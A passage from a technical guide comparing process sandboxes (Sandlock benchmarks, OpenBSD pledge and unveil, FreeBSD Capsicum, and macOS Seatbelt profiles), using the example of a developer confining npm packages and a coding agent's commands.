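|---|---|---|---|
| Running `/bin/echo` | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times as long as Sandlock |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the unprotected rate |
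| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the unprotected rate |
| Time within which 99% of Redis requests finish | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | Roughly three times as long as without a sandbox |
| Median round trip of a 256-byte message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The small differences in the rates for Redis, an in-memory database, are within the variation between runs. But this test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so the kernel made nearly all the decisions. The result is evidence that Landlock and a seccomp filter add little overhead, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of supervision.

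The slowdown from supervision is clearer in the message test. With both programs in the sandbox, the supervisor handled every message they sent, and the median round trip rose by 35 microseconds. The slowest 1% took at least 114 microseconds, compared with 33 without a sandbox. The added delay hardly matters for a request to a language model, which takes 0.1 to 10 seconds by the paper's estimate.

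Wang and Zheng give no timings for captured writes, which would matter more to Ana. A round trip involves two sends, so each supervised call added about 17 microseconds. At that rate, supervising 100,000 file operations during `npm install` would add about 1.7 seconds, but redirecting a write probably takes more work than forwarding a message.

The difference in start-up time matters most for an agent that launches a new sandbox for every command. At thirty commands a minute, start-up would take about eight seconds of each minute with Docker and less than a fifth of a second with Sandlock. An agent that keeps one container open for the whole session would avoid most of Docker's delay.

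The paper's comparison with other tools is less certain. It lists start-up times of about 30 ms for bubblewrap, 100 ms for Firecracker (which runs microVMs, small virtual machines with their own kernels), 200 ms for gVisor (a program that handles most system calls itself) and 300 ms for Docker without root. The paper's experiments did not test any of these four, and the only other tool they tested was Docker in its usual form, with root.

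The researchers ran ten fixed tests of Sandlock's protection, and all had the expected outcome. Six tested whether it allowed file reads, file writes and network connections within the policy and blocked them outside it. Two tested whether one pipeline stage could read a private folder while another couldn't, and two tried to exceed the process and memory limits. The results show that the rules work in ordinary use, but no test involved an attacker who adapts to failure or a second thread that changes an address during a check. The claim that Sandlock is safe from such races therefore rests on its copy-and-act design, not on these tests.

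The developers evaluated their own tool on one machine, and they call the evaluation preliminary. Their threat model excludes kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM where hostile users share a machine. They also assume the supervisor is sound. Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of code, and its supervisor runs outside the sandbox with Ana's rights while it processes addresses and arguments that a malicious package may have written. A flaw in that code could give the package access to everything the sandbox was meant to protect, including her SSH key.

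## OpenBSD pledge and unveil: programs that give up powers

The Linux sandboxes described so far rely on a launcher or supervisor to restrict the program. On OpenBSD, a Unix system whose developers concentrate on security, the program's author usually adds the restrictions. Many programs need broad access only while they start, for example to read a configuration file or open a network socket. An OpenBSD program finishes this setup, then uses the system call `pledge` to limit itself to certain classes of operations from then on. A second call, `unveil`, hides the parts of the file system that the program doesn't need.

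This design is meant for programs that have bugs but aren't malicious. If an attacker takes over a pledged program by sending it a malformed file, the attacker's code is also bound by the program's promises. The design wasn't meant for malicious packages, because they would never call pledge to restrict themselves.

### From tame to pledge

Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, proposed pledge in July 2015 under the name tame. *Tame et OpenBSD* (patrick_g, 2015) reports his objections to similar mechanisms that already existed. He argued that Capsicum, the sandbox built into FreeBSD, required developers to rewrite their programs extensively, and that older tools such as systrace, which checked system calls against a policy, lacked granularity. He also objected to filters written in BPF, the approach seccomp takes. isopenbsdsecu.re's *Pledge* quotes him as calling it "insane" to need a second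 program that observes the first.

OpenBSD's developers were well placed to offer something simpler because their project maintains its own kernel, C library and basic programs. On Linux, different people maintain these parts, so a library update can break a seccomp allow list. The OpenBSD project chose the classes by studying the way many programs use the library. A programmer can therefore ask for "reading files" without knowing which calls the library makes to read a file.

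On 9 October 2015, deraadt renamed `tame` to `pledge` (deraadt 2015, commit log). The call first appeared in OpenBSD 5.9, and `unveil` followed in version 6.4.

### Promises

`pledge(promises, execpromises)` takes two strings of keywords separated by spaces. The first applies to the running program, and the second to any program it starts later. Passing NULL for either argument leaves its current value unchanged. For example, a program that has finished opening its files could call `pledge("stdio", NULL)`.

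There are about three dozen promises, according to the current manual page, OpenBSD's *pledge(2)*. These matter most for the examples here:

| Promise | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `stdio` | Managing memory, reading and writing files that are already open, and other operations generally considered safe |
| `rpath` | Opening files for reading and looking up their properties |
| `wpath` | Opening files for writing |
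| `cpath` | Creating and removing files |
| `fattr` | Changing a file's permissions and timestamps |
| `inet` | Internet sockets |
| `unix` | Local Unix sockets |
| `dns` | Looking up hostnames |
| `getpw` | Looking up users and groups |
| `proc` | Creating processes with fork and sending signals |
| `exec` | Starting another program with execve |
| `prot_exec` | Making memory executable, which JavaScript engines need |
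| `unveil` | Calling `unveil` |
| `error` | Returning an error on a violation instead of killing the process |

If a program passes pledge an empty string, the only system call it can make is the one for exiting. It can still do calculations in memory it shares with another process.

The kernel often checks more than the type of call. Under `dns`, for example, a program can create only a special kind of socket, which the C library uses for hostname lookups on port 53, so the kernel can distinguish a lookup from an ordinary connection. Device control commands (`ioctl`) are mostly blocked, and promises such as `audio` and `tape` restore only the commands for the devices they name. After its first call to `pledge`, whatever the promises, a process also can't set the setuid bit on a file.

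Some exceptions depend on file paths, which a seccomp filter can't read. A program that prints the local time needs the system's time zone file, even if it has promised not to open any files. The kernel lets the C library open this file and a few others, such as the list of DNS servers, through a call that applications can't use themselves.

A process with the `unix` promise can connect to a local socket at any path, even without `rpath` or `wpath`. This leaves the same gap as an exposed D-Bus socket on Linux, so the program should also use `unveil`, which applies to these sockets.

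A program can call `pledge` again to drop more promises, but it can't get any back. An attempt to do so fails with an error.

### What happens when a program breaks a promise

When a process violates its pledge, the kernel usually kills it with a signal (SIGABRT) that the program can't catch. If possible, the kernel also saves the process's memory to a core file so that a developer can find the operation responsible. The system marks the process with the letter P in its record of finished commands.

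With the `error` promise, a forbidden call fails with "Function not implemented" instead of killing the process, and the program continues. OpenBSD's developers urged "EXTREME CAUTION" when they introduced it, in text reproduced in bsdb0y's *openbsd intro to update on pledge*. Many programs and libraries never check whether a system call succeeded, and one that continues after an unexpected failure is in a state its author never tested. An attacker may find this state easier to exploit, and killing the process avoids that risk.

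The developers added `error` for cases where one program restricts another. For example, someone might want to start a text editor without network access, although the editor's author assumed it would have some. If the editor then calls `pledge` and asks for promises it doesn't have, under `error` the kernel ignores the extra ones and reports success, so the editor can continue past that call.

### Hiding the file system with unveil

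A promise such as `rpath` covers every file that the user may read. A program can narrow this access by calling `unveil(path, permissions)`. The first call hides the whole file system except the given path, and each further call adds a path. OpenBSD's *unveil* lists four permissions: `r` for reading, `w` for writing, `x` for executing, and `c` for creating and removing.

A permission on a folder covers everything in it, unless another call names a path further down. Landlock, the nearest counterpart on Linux, differs because rules in one layer can only add access. With `unveil`, a program could allow `rwc` on Ana's project folder and then no permissions on the `.env` file in it, to keep the database passwords out of reach.

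If a program tries to open a file that it hasn't unveiled, it gets "No such file or directory", as in the bubblewrap sandbox. If it has unveiled the file but without the necessary permission, it gets "Permission denied". Neither error kills the process. OpenBSD's *Intermediate "Hidden" unveils* explains that, before version 6.5, a program that unveiled `/home/beck/Downloads` could also look up the properties of its parent folders, `/home/beck` and `/home`.

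When the list is complete, the program should lock it by calling `unveil(NULL, NULL)` or by calling `pledge` without the `unveil` promise. Otherwise an attacker who takes over the program can unveil more paths.

The kernel records which folder exists when a program calls `unveil`, so if that folder is deleted, a new one with the same name appears not to exist. It records a file by its name within its folder, so a replacement file stays visible. A program that unveils a build folder once would therefore lose access to it when a build deletes and recreates it. The manual suggests that unveiling the folders in which a program works is often easier than listing individual files.

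### A program that reads one file and writes one result

The following C program counts the lines in one file and writes the total to another. A real program would do something more error-prone with its input, such as decoding an image, but the calls would go in the same places.

```
#include <err.h>
#include <stdio.h>
#include <unistd.h>

int main(int argc, char *argv[])
{
    FILE *in, *out;
    long lines = 0;
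    int c;

    if (argc != 3)
        errx(1, "usage: count input output");

    /* 1. Open the input while everything is still allowed. */
    if ((in = fopen(argv[1], "r")) == NULL)
        err(1, "%s", argv[1]);

    /* 2. Hide all files except the output. */
    if (unveil(argv[2], "wc") == -1)
        err(1, "unveil");

    /* 3. Give up everything except writing a file. */
    if (pledge("stdio wpath cpath", NULL) == -1)
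        err(1, "pledge");

    /* 4. Process the untrusted data. */
    while ((c = getc(in)) != EOF)
        if (c == '\n')
            lines++;
    if (ferror(in))
        errx(1, "could not read the input");

    /* 5. Open the output, then give up opening files. */
    if ((out = fopen(argv[2], "w")) == NULL)
        err(1, "%s", argv[2]);
    if (pledge("stdio", NULL) == -1)
        err(1, "pledge");

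    /* 6. Write the result. */
    fprintf(out, "%ld\n", lines);
    if (fclose(out) == EOF)
        err(1, "%s", argv[2]);
    return 0;
}
```

Step 4 is the dangerous one, because an attacker may have written the input. Suppose a bug there lets the attacker run code inside the process. If that code tries to read Ana's SSH key, the kernel kills the process, because it no longer has `rpath`. The kernel also kills it for trying to open a network connection or start a shell. The process can still write files under `wpath`, but `unveil` hides Ana's shell startup file, so trying to overwrite it fails with "No such file or directory". The attacker can still read the input, which is already open, and put false data in the output.

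The call to `pledge` in step 3 also locks the list of unveiled paths, because it omits the `unveil` promise. The program could avoid `unveil` by opening both files in step 1 and keeping only `stdio`, but it would then erase the old result before checking whether the input was readable.

Larger programs often can't give up much, because one part always needs the network and another always needs files. In *Privilege Separation and Pledge*, de Raadt recommends splitting such a program into several processes, each with its own promises. The time service, for instance, has one process for DNS lookups and another to talk to time servers. Each process can also have its own `unveil` limits. OpenBSD's *The Evolution of unveil* gives the example of acme-client, which obtains certificates for websites. Its file-handling process unveils the certificate folder, while its network process unveils only a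 file of trusted authorities.

### What a new program inherits

A child process created with fork keeps its parent's promises and unveiled paths. A new program started with execve normally has no pledge restrictions and a full view of the file system, but according to the manual it "hopefully makes a new pledge soon". Seccomp filters and Landlock rulesets, by contrast, stay in force after execve.

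A process needs the `exec` promise to start another program. An attacker who takes over a process with this promise can leave the sandbox by starting a program of their choice. The FreeBSD developer Chisnall called this "the execve hole" and said it was why he wasn't interested in pledge as a way to enforce limits. Maste, in *curtain* (2022), replied that a program can't use the hole unless its author has asked for `exec`, but agreed that the new program doesn't inherit the limits.

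The second argument of `pledge`, `execpromises`, closes part of the hole. If a process has set it, the next program the process executes starts with those promises. The kernel refuses to start a setuid program from such a process, so an attacker can't use the promises to make a root program fail halfway through a task.

`unveil` has no equivalent. In slides from 2019, OpenBSD's *Future Work* described its behaviour across execve as "still in flux", and the current manual states that the new program starts without any unveils. The manual explains that `unveil` is intended to protect the program whose developer designed the restrictions, and that removing parts of the file system for arbitrary programs is "a dangerous concept". Programs can behave badly when their files disappear. Bubblewrap does remove parts of the file system for arbitrary programs, and many of them work.

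As on Linux, the new program also keeps any open files that the launcher has not marked to close, according to the manual text in *jcs's openbsd hax*.

### Confining npm test from outside

Suppose Ana's laptop runs OpenBSD. The authors of her packages haven't called `pledge`, so her launcher has to use `execpromises`:

```
pledge(NULL, "stdio rpath wpath cpath fattr flock tty getpw "
             "proc exec prot_exec error");
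execve("npm test");    /* simplified */
```

She would have to find the exact list by trial and error. This one leaves out `inet`, `dns` and `unix`, so a package can't send anything over the network. The supplyhub script could still read her SSH key, because npm needs `rpath` to load the packages, and `rpath` applies to every file she can read. The launcher can't use `unveil` to hide the key, because those restrictions end at the `execve`.

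Writing is a bigger problem because, with `wpath`, a package could store the stolen key in a file for later or change Ana's shell startup file. The next time she opened a terminal, the shell would run the altered file with network access and no pledge restrictions.

If the tests start their own server, Ana has to add `inet`, which allows connections to the whole internet as well as to the laptop itself. `npm install` needs `inet` and `dns` anyway. `pledge` can't restrict either promise to the package registry, and it has no equivalent of Landlock's rules for ports.

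The manual specifies which promises the next program starts with, but doesn't explicitly cover what happens when that program starts another. Since `npm test` starts the JavaScript engine through a shell, Ana should check that the engine is still restricted before relying on them.

The engine's developers could protect Ana better than she can herself by having the engine call `unveil` and `pledge` before it loads any packages. The packages would run under those limits because they share the engine's process, but programs that the tests start would again see every file. Ana's most practical choice on OpenBSD is probably a separate user account for the agent. Ordinary file permissions then keep the agent away from her key, and `execpromises` can cut off the network for test runs.

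People wanted a launcher early on. Evans (2015) wrote a small command to restrict another program, so that `tame -w cp from to` could overwrite existing files but not create new ones. He was unsure whether it made sense, given how tame was designed.

### Adoption across the system

The developers set out to use `pledge` in nearly every program that comes with OpenBSD, including some that hardly need it. Ted Unangst writes in flak's *going full pledge* that anyone with an exploitable bug in `id`, which prints the user's ID, probably has worse problems. But he argues that converting so many programs proved the idea, because a mechanism that works for five programs can turn out to be too much effort for the next five, while success with a hundred makes the next hundred look manageable.

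The work also exposed what Unangst calls "interesting bugs and misfeatures", because a violation kills the process. A developer writes down what a program should need, runs it, and gets a core file from the first place where it does something else. The cause may be a mistake in the promises, an old bug, or an access that the program never needed. The restrictions can also cause bugs, such as a recently fixed one in the lookup tool `dig`, whose restrictions conflicted with the way it opened the list of DNS servers.

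`unveil` spread more slowly than `pledge`. OpenBSD slides from 2019 list more than 60 base programs that used it within about a year of its release, including `ntpd`, `passwd`, `ps` and `tcpdump`. Developers are still adding both calls to small tools, most recently `ypmatch`, `ypwhich` and `yppoll`, according to OpenBSD's changelog. Third-party software, which OpenBSD distributes as ports, uses the calls only if its authors or the port's maintainer added them.

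### Changes in 2025 and 2026

OpenBSD can change these interfaces quickly because it controls most of the programs that use them. The largest recent change removed the promise `tmppath`, which let a program create and use files in `/tmp`. According to the commit message (OpenBSD, 2026), de Raadt and Bob Beck had invented `unveil` after failing to extend `tmppath` to other folders, but had never deleted `tmppath` because the work looked complicated.

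A report from David Leadbeater prompted OpenBSD's developers to remove the `tmppath` promise. In two weeks they removed it from all base programs, and the 18 ports that used it were also fixed. Since March 2026, a program that still requests `tmppath` gets an error. Its author has to request `rpath wpath cpath` instead and use `unveil` to limit those promises to `/tmp`.

Polo's *drop tmppath from got-notify-http* (2026) describes such a conversion for a tool that sends notifications over the web. The forced change made the program safer, because the old version could read the whole file system and the new one can access only `/tmp` and a file of trusted certificates. Polo regretted that he couldn't also remove read access to `/tmp` once the temporary file existed.

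The developers released the change as a security patch for OpenBSD 7.7 and 7.8 rather than waiting for the next release. Bluhm (2026) announced it in *OpenBSD Errata* on 4 March and warned users that they might have to update some ports first. Landlock's developers, by contrast, try not to break existing programs.

The same patch corrected how the kernel checks the special paths that pledged programs may open. The old code cleaned up each path a second time before checking it, which created a problem similar to a check-then-use race, according to the commit message. Version 7.9, released in May 2026, added the separate call that the C library uses to open those files. Until then, any code in a pledged program could open them. The descriptors from this call are read-only and can't be passed to another process, according to the release notes by OpenBSD (2026).

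`unveil` has also had flaws. OpenBSD notes that version 7.7 fixed possible races in which one thread changed the list of paths while another was looking up a file. Version 7.9 fixed a mistake in how `unveil` treated certain mounted file systems. Version 8.0, from October 2026, further improves both `pledge` and `unveil`, according to Linuxiac's *OpenBSD 8.0 Released with 64-vCPU VM Support, Intel Arc Graphics*.

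### Capsicum: no names, only descriptors

Unlike pledge and unveil, FreeBSD's Capsicum, which Watson, Anderson and colleagues presented in 2010, controls access through descriptors. After a program calls `cap_enter` to enter capability mode, it can no longer refer to anything by a global name such as a file path, process ID or network address. It can use only the descriptors it already holds and those it receives from other processes. Each descriptor can carry a list of rights, such as permission to read a file but not write to it. A program that holds a descriptor for a folder can open files inside it.

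A program could escape such a folder through the path component `..`, which leads to the folder above, so Capsicum at first refused every path that contained it. Maste explains that the kernel now accepts `..` if it leads to a folder that the same lookup has already passed through.

In capability mode, the line-counting program would open its input and a descriptor for the output folder, then call `cap_enter`. This is stricter than `pledge("stdio wpath cpath", NULL)` alone, because the program can never use ordinary paths again. The restriction also applies to child processes and to any new program the process starts, so the process can't escape it by calling `execve`. However, any library function that opens a file by its path stops working, which is what de Raadt meant by a major rewrite. The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp disputes this because Capsicum's developers aimed for few changes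 to existing software.

The 2010 paper's main evidence is a comparison of the sandboxes in Chromium, the browser behind Google Chrome. Watson and colleagues counted the lines of code that each sandbox needed:

| System and mechanism | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| Windows, access control lists | 22,350 |
| Linux, seccomp | 11,301 |
| Linux, chroot with a setuid helper | 605 |
| macOS, Seatbelt | 560 |
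| Linux, SELinux | 200 |
| FreeBSD, Capsicum | About 100 |

These numbers measure how much work it takes to adopt a mechanism, not how well it protects. Chromium was a favourable case for Capsicum because its developers had already split the browser into processes that pass descriptors between them, while De Raadt's objection concerns the many programs that nobody has split. Seccomp had only its strict mode in 2010, so most of those 11,301 lines worked around the blocked system calls that a browser needs.

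### Pledge on Linux

After de Raadt published slides about pledge in 2015, the seccomp developer Kees Cook responded on his blog. In *evolution of seccomp* (Kees, 2015), he considered pledge the same idea as seccomp but less granular, and thought a library could easily reproduce it on Linux by sorting system calls into categories.

Justine Tunney's port, published in 2022, does roughly that by translating promises into seccomp filters and using Landlock for `unveil`. It also includes a command that applies both to an existing program. Ana has no such command on OpenBSD. On Linux, her launcher could use it to give `npm test` a short list of promises and a view limited to the project folder and the system's libraries. The shell and JavaScript engine would inherit both restrictions.

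Pledge can't be translated exactly into seccomp filters. OpenBSD's kernel recognises the C library's sockets for hostname lookups and its requests for the time zone file, while a seccomp filter receives only numbers. An OpenBSD server can also keep few powers for itself and start a helper with many, but a Linux program inherits the filters of the process that starts it, so the helper can't have more access than those filters allow.

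### Are coarse promises worth having?

Cook's remark about granularity is the most common objection to `pledge`. A program that needs one kind of network operation gets the whole `inet` class, which exposes kernel code the program will never use. `pledge` therefore reduces the kernel's attack surface less than a tailored filter could, though most developers never write such a filter. isopenbsdsecu.re, a site that assesses OpenBSD's security features critically, still considers this a small drawback given how much easier `pledge` is to use.

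The blogger apenwarr (2015), in *It's a bird, it's a plane, it's*, agreed that ordinary programmers could understand the new call, but doubted that making a program "less exploitable" achieves much. He pointed to the mail server qmail, whose author had divided it among several user accounts and later concluded that this had not improved its security. Slides by OpenBSD (2017), however, list `pledge` among defences spanning 17 years and state that "one mitigation need not fix ALL the problems".

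The qmail example is also weaker evidence about theft than about break-ins. Pledging only `stdio` doesn't make a bug in an image decoder harder to exploit, but an attacker who takes over the decoder can't open the SSH key or connect to a server without a second flaw, either in the kernel or in a process that the decoder communicates with.

The harder problem is that `pledge` and `unveil` rely on the program's author. Cook noted that `pledge` is optional, just like seccomp. Developers can leave it out, but users of a pledged program generally have no setting to turn the promises off, so the protection doesn't depend on their choices. An author can still list too many promises, drop one too late or forget to lock `unveil`, and users have no simple way to tell. The approach works best where one project can correct all its programs at once, as OpenBSD did with `tmppath`. It helps least with code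 like Ana's packages, which come from thousands of authors, any of whom may be the attacker.

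## macOS Seatbelt and the sandbox-exec command

On macOS, a user can sandbox `npm install` without modifying npm, which is hard to do on OpenBSD. The `sandbox-exec` command starts a program under a profile, a list of rules that macOS enforces on the program and its child processes. Running it doesn't require administrator rights. But Apple has deprecated the command and has never publicly documented the profile language.

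The sandbox first appeared in Mac OS X 10.5 in 2007, and people still call it Seatbelt, its old code name. *State of the Sandbox* (Blochberger, 2019) reports that programs could initially bypass it easily and that Apple was almost the only user, applying it mainly to its own system processes. In 2011, Apple added App Sandbox, a ready-made policy for apps.

### From the profile to the kernel

Profiles are short programs in a dialect of Scheme, a language that puts every instruction in parentheses. Blazakis (2011), in *The Apple Sandbox*, worked out how a profile takes effect by analysing Apple's compiled code:

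1. `sandbox-exec` passes the profile to a library in its own process.
2. The library runs the profile in a Scheme interpreter, based on the open-source TinyScheme, and produces a compact table of tests.
3. A system call hands the table to the kernel.
4. A kernel extension called Sandbox attaches the table to the process.
5. `sandbox-exec` starts the requested program, which inherits the limits.

Apple runs the complicated Scheme interpreter in an ordinary process. Blazakis says he had hoped to find it in the kernel, where a flaw would be valuable to an attacker. The kernel does have to match file paths against regular expressions (text patterns), so Apple wrote a second kernel extension for that.

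The Sandbox extension relies on the TrustedBSD mandatory access control framework, which Robert Watson, later one of Capsicum's designers, originally wrote for FreeBSD. Like Linux Security Modules, the framework gives the kernel hooks, fixed points where an extension can refuse an operation. Apple's kernel has around 300 of these hooks, according to *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024).

### What happens when a program opens a file

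Suppose a package's install script tries to read `/Users/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`:

1. The script calls `open`. The kernel follows the path to the file, then calls the hook for opening files.
2. The Sandbox extension translates the hook into an operation from the profile language, in this case `file-read-data`.
3. It checks Apple's platform policy, which applies to every process on the Mac. If this policy denies the operation, the call fails.
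4. Otherwise, it checks the process's own table. The table has a starting point for each operation, from which the extension runs one test after another until it reaches "allow" or "deny".
5. If the answer is "deny", the script gets the error "Operation not permitted" and the extension writes an entry in the system log.

Seatbelt checks a file's real location, as Landlock does, so profiles have to use real paths. On macOS, `/tmp` is a symbolic link to `/private/tmp`, so a rule for `/tmp` alone doesn't match the files there.

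Restrictions typically apply when a program acquires a resource, according to Apple's *sandbox_init(3)* (2017). Files opened before the policy applies stay usable, as on Linux and OpenBSD. Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox* describes how processes commonly rely on this by opening what they need before applying the policy.

### Operations and filters

A rule consists of a decision (`allow` or `deny`), one or more operations and optional filters, which limit the rule to certain files, addresses or services. For example, *SandBlaster* (Deaconescu, Deshotels and colleagues, 2016) gives the rule `(allow network-outbound (remote tcp "localhost:22"))`, which allows connections only to port 22 on the same machine. An asterisk covers a family of operations, so `file-write*` includes creating, changing and deleting files.

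These filters matter most for Ana:

| Filter | What it matches |
|---|---|
| `(literal "/path")` | Exactly that path |
| `(subpath "/path")` | That folder and everything in it |
| `(regex #"pattern")` | Paths that fit a regular expression |
| `(remote tcp "localhost:8080")` | Outgoing TCP connections to that port on the same Mac |
| `(global-name "service")` | A system service with that name |

If a rule lists several filters, it applies when any of them matches. `require-all` and `require-not` allow finer combinations. North Pole Security's *Sandbox Rules* gives an example that lets a program write in its working folder except in the `.git` folder, where Git stores the project's history. Ana could protect the `.env` file that holds her database passwords in the same way. A single layer of Landlock rules can't make this kind of exception.

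When two rules for the same operation conflict, the later one wins, because the compiler puts later rules at the front of the table and the first match decides. A `deny` that makes an exception therefore has to come after the broader `allow`, which is easy to get wrong. *SandBlaster* includes a sample profile that denies one file in `/bin` and then allows the rest of the folder. The paper says the kernel applies the `deny` rule first and protects the file, but the compiled version of the same profile, printed a few pages later, tests the `allow` rule first, so the file would be readable.

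The rule `(deny default)` blocks every operation that no other rule covers. Deaconescu and colleagues found that 103 of the 121 profiles built into iOS 9.3.1, which uses the same kind of sandbox, deny by default. A profile that starts with `(allow default)` and then lists exceptions permits any harmful operation its author failed to list.

Profiles can also take parameters, so the same file works for different projects. `(param "PROJECT")` stands for a value that the user supplies when starting the program.

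### A profile for npm install

Ana's project is in `/Users/ana/shop`. A proxy on port 8080 of her Mac, outside the sandbox, forwards connections to the package registry and refuses all others. The following profile adapts one from Trail of Bits' *seatbelt-sandboxer*, a set of instructions from which a coding agent can generate profiles:

```
(version 1)         ; has to come first
(deny default)      ; refuse whatever no rule below allows

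;; Start programs, signal them and read facts about the system
(allow process-fork)
(allow process-exec*)
(allow signal (target self) (target children))
(allow sysctl-read)

;; Look up the properties of any file, but not its contents
(allow file-read-metadata)

;; Read system files and installed programs
(allow file-read-data
  (literal "/")
  (subpath "/usr") (subpath "/bin") (subpath "/sbin")
  (subpath "/System") (subpath "/Library")
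  (subpath "/opt")                    ; software from Homebrew
  (subpath "/private/etc")
  (subpath "/private/var/db/timezone")
  (subpath "/private/var/select")     ; the choice of shell
  (literal "/dev/null") (literal "/dev/urandom"))

;; Read and change the project
(allow file-read* file-write* (subpath (param "PROJECT")))
(allow file-write-data (literal "/dev/null"))

;; Connect to the proxy on this Mac and nowhere else
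(allow network-outbound (remote tcp "localhost:8080"))

;; Contact one system service, the system log
(allow mach-lookup (global-name "com.apple.system.logger"))

;; Keep the SSH keys out of reach, whatever the rules above allow
(deny file-read* file-write* (subpath (param "KEYS")))
```

Even without the last rule, a package couldn't read the key's contents, because no other rule allows it. But the last rule also stops packages from finding out whether the key exists and how large it is, which `file-read-metadata` would otherwise permit. It also protects the key if Ana later broadens the rules above it, for example by allowing reads in her whole home folder.

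The rule for file properties is broad because programs look up the parent folders of the files they use. A `subpath` rule for the project doesn't cover parent folders such as `/Users` and `/Users/ana`. The code of *clash 0.5.3*, a tool that generates profiles, has a comment explaining this.

This command starts the installation:

```
env -i \
  PATH=/opt/homebrew/bin:/usr/bin:/bin \
  HOME=/Users/ana/shop/.sandbox \
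  TMPDIR=/Users/ana/shop/.sandbox \
  HTTPS_PROXY=http://127.0.0.1:8080 \
  sandbox-exec -f /Users/ana/profiles/npm.sb \
    -D PROJECT=/Users/ana/shop \
    -D KEYS=/Users/ana/.ssh \
    npm install
```

The `-f` option names the profile, and each `-D` sets a parameter. `env -i` removes Ana's environment variables. `HOME` and `TMPDIR` direct npm's cache and temporary files to a folder she created in the project. She keeps the profile outside the project because a package could otherwise edit it and gain more access the next time she ran the command.

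Ana can check the most important rule by replacing `npm install` with `cat /Users/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`, which should fail with "Operation not permitted". She will probably have to add a few rules before everything works. The proxy looks up the registry's address, so the profile doesn't need to allow DNS lookups.

Ana shouldn't replace the proxy with a hostname rule for the registry, even though North Pole Security's documentation also shows a hostname as a network destination. As with Landlock, the kernel never receives the name.

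`npm test` needs a different network rule. If the tests start their own server, Ana has to let them accept and make connections on the Mac itself. Seatbelt has no equivalent of a network namespace with its own loopback device, so unless she limits the rule to certain ports, the tests could also reach a database or any other server running on her laptop.

### System services and Mach messages

macOS programs rely on separate system services for many tasks, such as looking up hostnames, logging and storing preferences. A program finds a service by name and sends it messages through Mach, a part of Apple's kernel. These services run outside the program's sandbox and have their own access to the system. A sandboxed program that can't open a file or connection itself may therefore be able to get a service to do it, as with D-Bus on Linux.

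A profile must use the `mach-lookup` operation to specify which services a program may contact. A rule that allows this operation without a filter lets the program look up any service. The code editor Zed had such a rule in its terminal sandbox until the change *Tighten macOS Seatbelt sandbox permissions* replaced it with a list of permitted services. Zed's developers also identified tasks that need no service, such as getting random numbers from a device file or the time from a system call.

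Apple's built-in "no-network" profile blocked sockets but let programs send Apple events, the messages Mac programs use to control one another. A confined program could use them to start another program outside the sandbox, where it had full network access. Apple has since deprecated all its built-in named profiles.

Blocking every service isn't practical for many programs. Trail of Bits warns that a program may hang if it can't reach a service it needs, which is harder to diagnose than an error. North Pole Security's profile generator always permits the services needed by logging, DNS, Apple's basic programming library and the security system. Each permitted service adds to the attack surface, and a malicious package could exploit a flaw in one to gain that service's powers without needing a kernel flaw.

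### Inheritance, nested sandboxes and resource limits

A process can't remove its sandbox, and its children inherit it. The profile above lets npm start any program, but that program runs under the same limits. A process can sandbox only itself, not another process that is already running, so the launcher has to apply the sandbox before it starts the untrusted program.

A company's administrators can require this launcher by using Santa, North Pole Security's tool for controlling what runs on the company's Macs. Santa can block a program unless the user starts it through a command that applies a chosen profile.

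Unlike Landlock and seccomp, Seatbelt doesn't let a confined process add a second set of rules. In the Apple forum thread *Restricting child process sandbox*, a developer reported that a child process couldn't set up its own sandbox if its parent already had one. Quinn, an Apple support engineer, confirmed that a child can't have a different profile from its parent.

Tools that use Seatbelt themselves run into problems inside a Seatbelt sandbox. If Ana starts a coding agent with `sandbox-exec`, the agent can't use the same command to put tighter limits on `npm test`. If the tests start Chromium, the browser can't confine its page-rendering processes. Ana can turn off the inner sandbox and run everything under the outer profile, which must then allow everything the agent and its commands need. Or she can leave the agent outside the sandbox and confine only the commands it runs.

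Seatbelt also doesn't limit memory, processor time or the number of processes. North Pole Security's list of Seatbelt operations includes opening the camera and changing firmware variables, but none that cover these resources, and macOS has no equivalent of Linux control groups. The shell's `ulimit` command can limit the processor time of each process, but not of the sandbox as a whole.

### App Sandbox and its entitlements

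App Sandbox uses the same kernel extension but applies a policy that Apple wrote. A developer turns it on with an entitlement, which is a statement in the app's code signature, and adds more entitlements for access to resources such as the network. The sandbox starts automatically when the app launches. Apple requires it for every app in the Mac App Store.

Apps in this sandbox have little access to the user's files until the user selects one in the system's Open dialog. Because that choice isn't known in advance, Seatbelt uses sandbox extensions to grant access at runtime. A process that can already read the file issues a token for it and passes the token to the confined app. The app redeems the token and can then open the file, provided its policy has a rule for tokens of that kind. It can give up the access when it has finished. Custom profiles can include such rules too, but the functions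 for issuing and redeeming tokens are private to Apple.

App Sandbox and `sandbox-exec` differ most in who sets the limits. An app's developer chooses its entitlements and signs them, while `sandbox-exec` lets Ana write the rules for software that someone else made. She could build and sign a small app that runs npm inside App Sandbox. Apple's *App Sandbox* lists a guide to embedding a command-line tool in a sandboxed app. But this is a lot of work to confine one command, and Apple would still define the policy.

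Many large apps sold outside the App Store also avoid App Sandbox. According to *Sandboxing on macOS*, their developers use custom policies because Apple's policy is opaque and inflexible.

### What "deprecated" means in practice

Apple's *SANDBOX-EXEC(1)* (2017), the manual page, calls the command "DEPRECATED" and tells developers who want to sandbox an app to adopt App Sandbox. The 2008 version that Blazakis reprinted has no such notice. In a February 2026 discussion of Igor_Wiwi's *macOS's Little-Known Command-Line Sandboxing Tool*, a developer quoted the same deprecation notice from the macOS 26.3 manual. The command still works nine years after the 2017 notice. Gas Town's *macOS sandbox-exec Research Report* (2026) describes a test on macOS 15 in which it worked without any warning, though this was one project's check on one machine.

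Several widely used tools depend on `sandbox-exec`. The build tool Bazel uses it to confine build steps (jmmv.dev, 2019). OpenAI's *codex-core*, the main component of the coding agent Codex, relies on the command being at `/usr/bin/sandbox-exec`. Anthropic's *sandbox-runtime* uses it on the Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. Participants in the February discussion also named Swift Package Manager, Apple's tool for building Swift software.

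The underlying sandbox is in no danger of disappearing soon, because Apple relies on it. Apple's published profile for the process that displays web pages in WebKit, Safari's engine, starts from `deny default`. Vollan (2026), in *[macOS] Remove duplicate sandbox rule*, shows that WebKit's developers were still editing their macOS rules in May. Apple could remove the `sandbox-exec` command and keep the sandbox itself, but other programs could still call the library directly, as Chromium already does.

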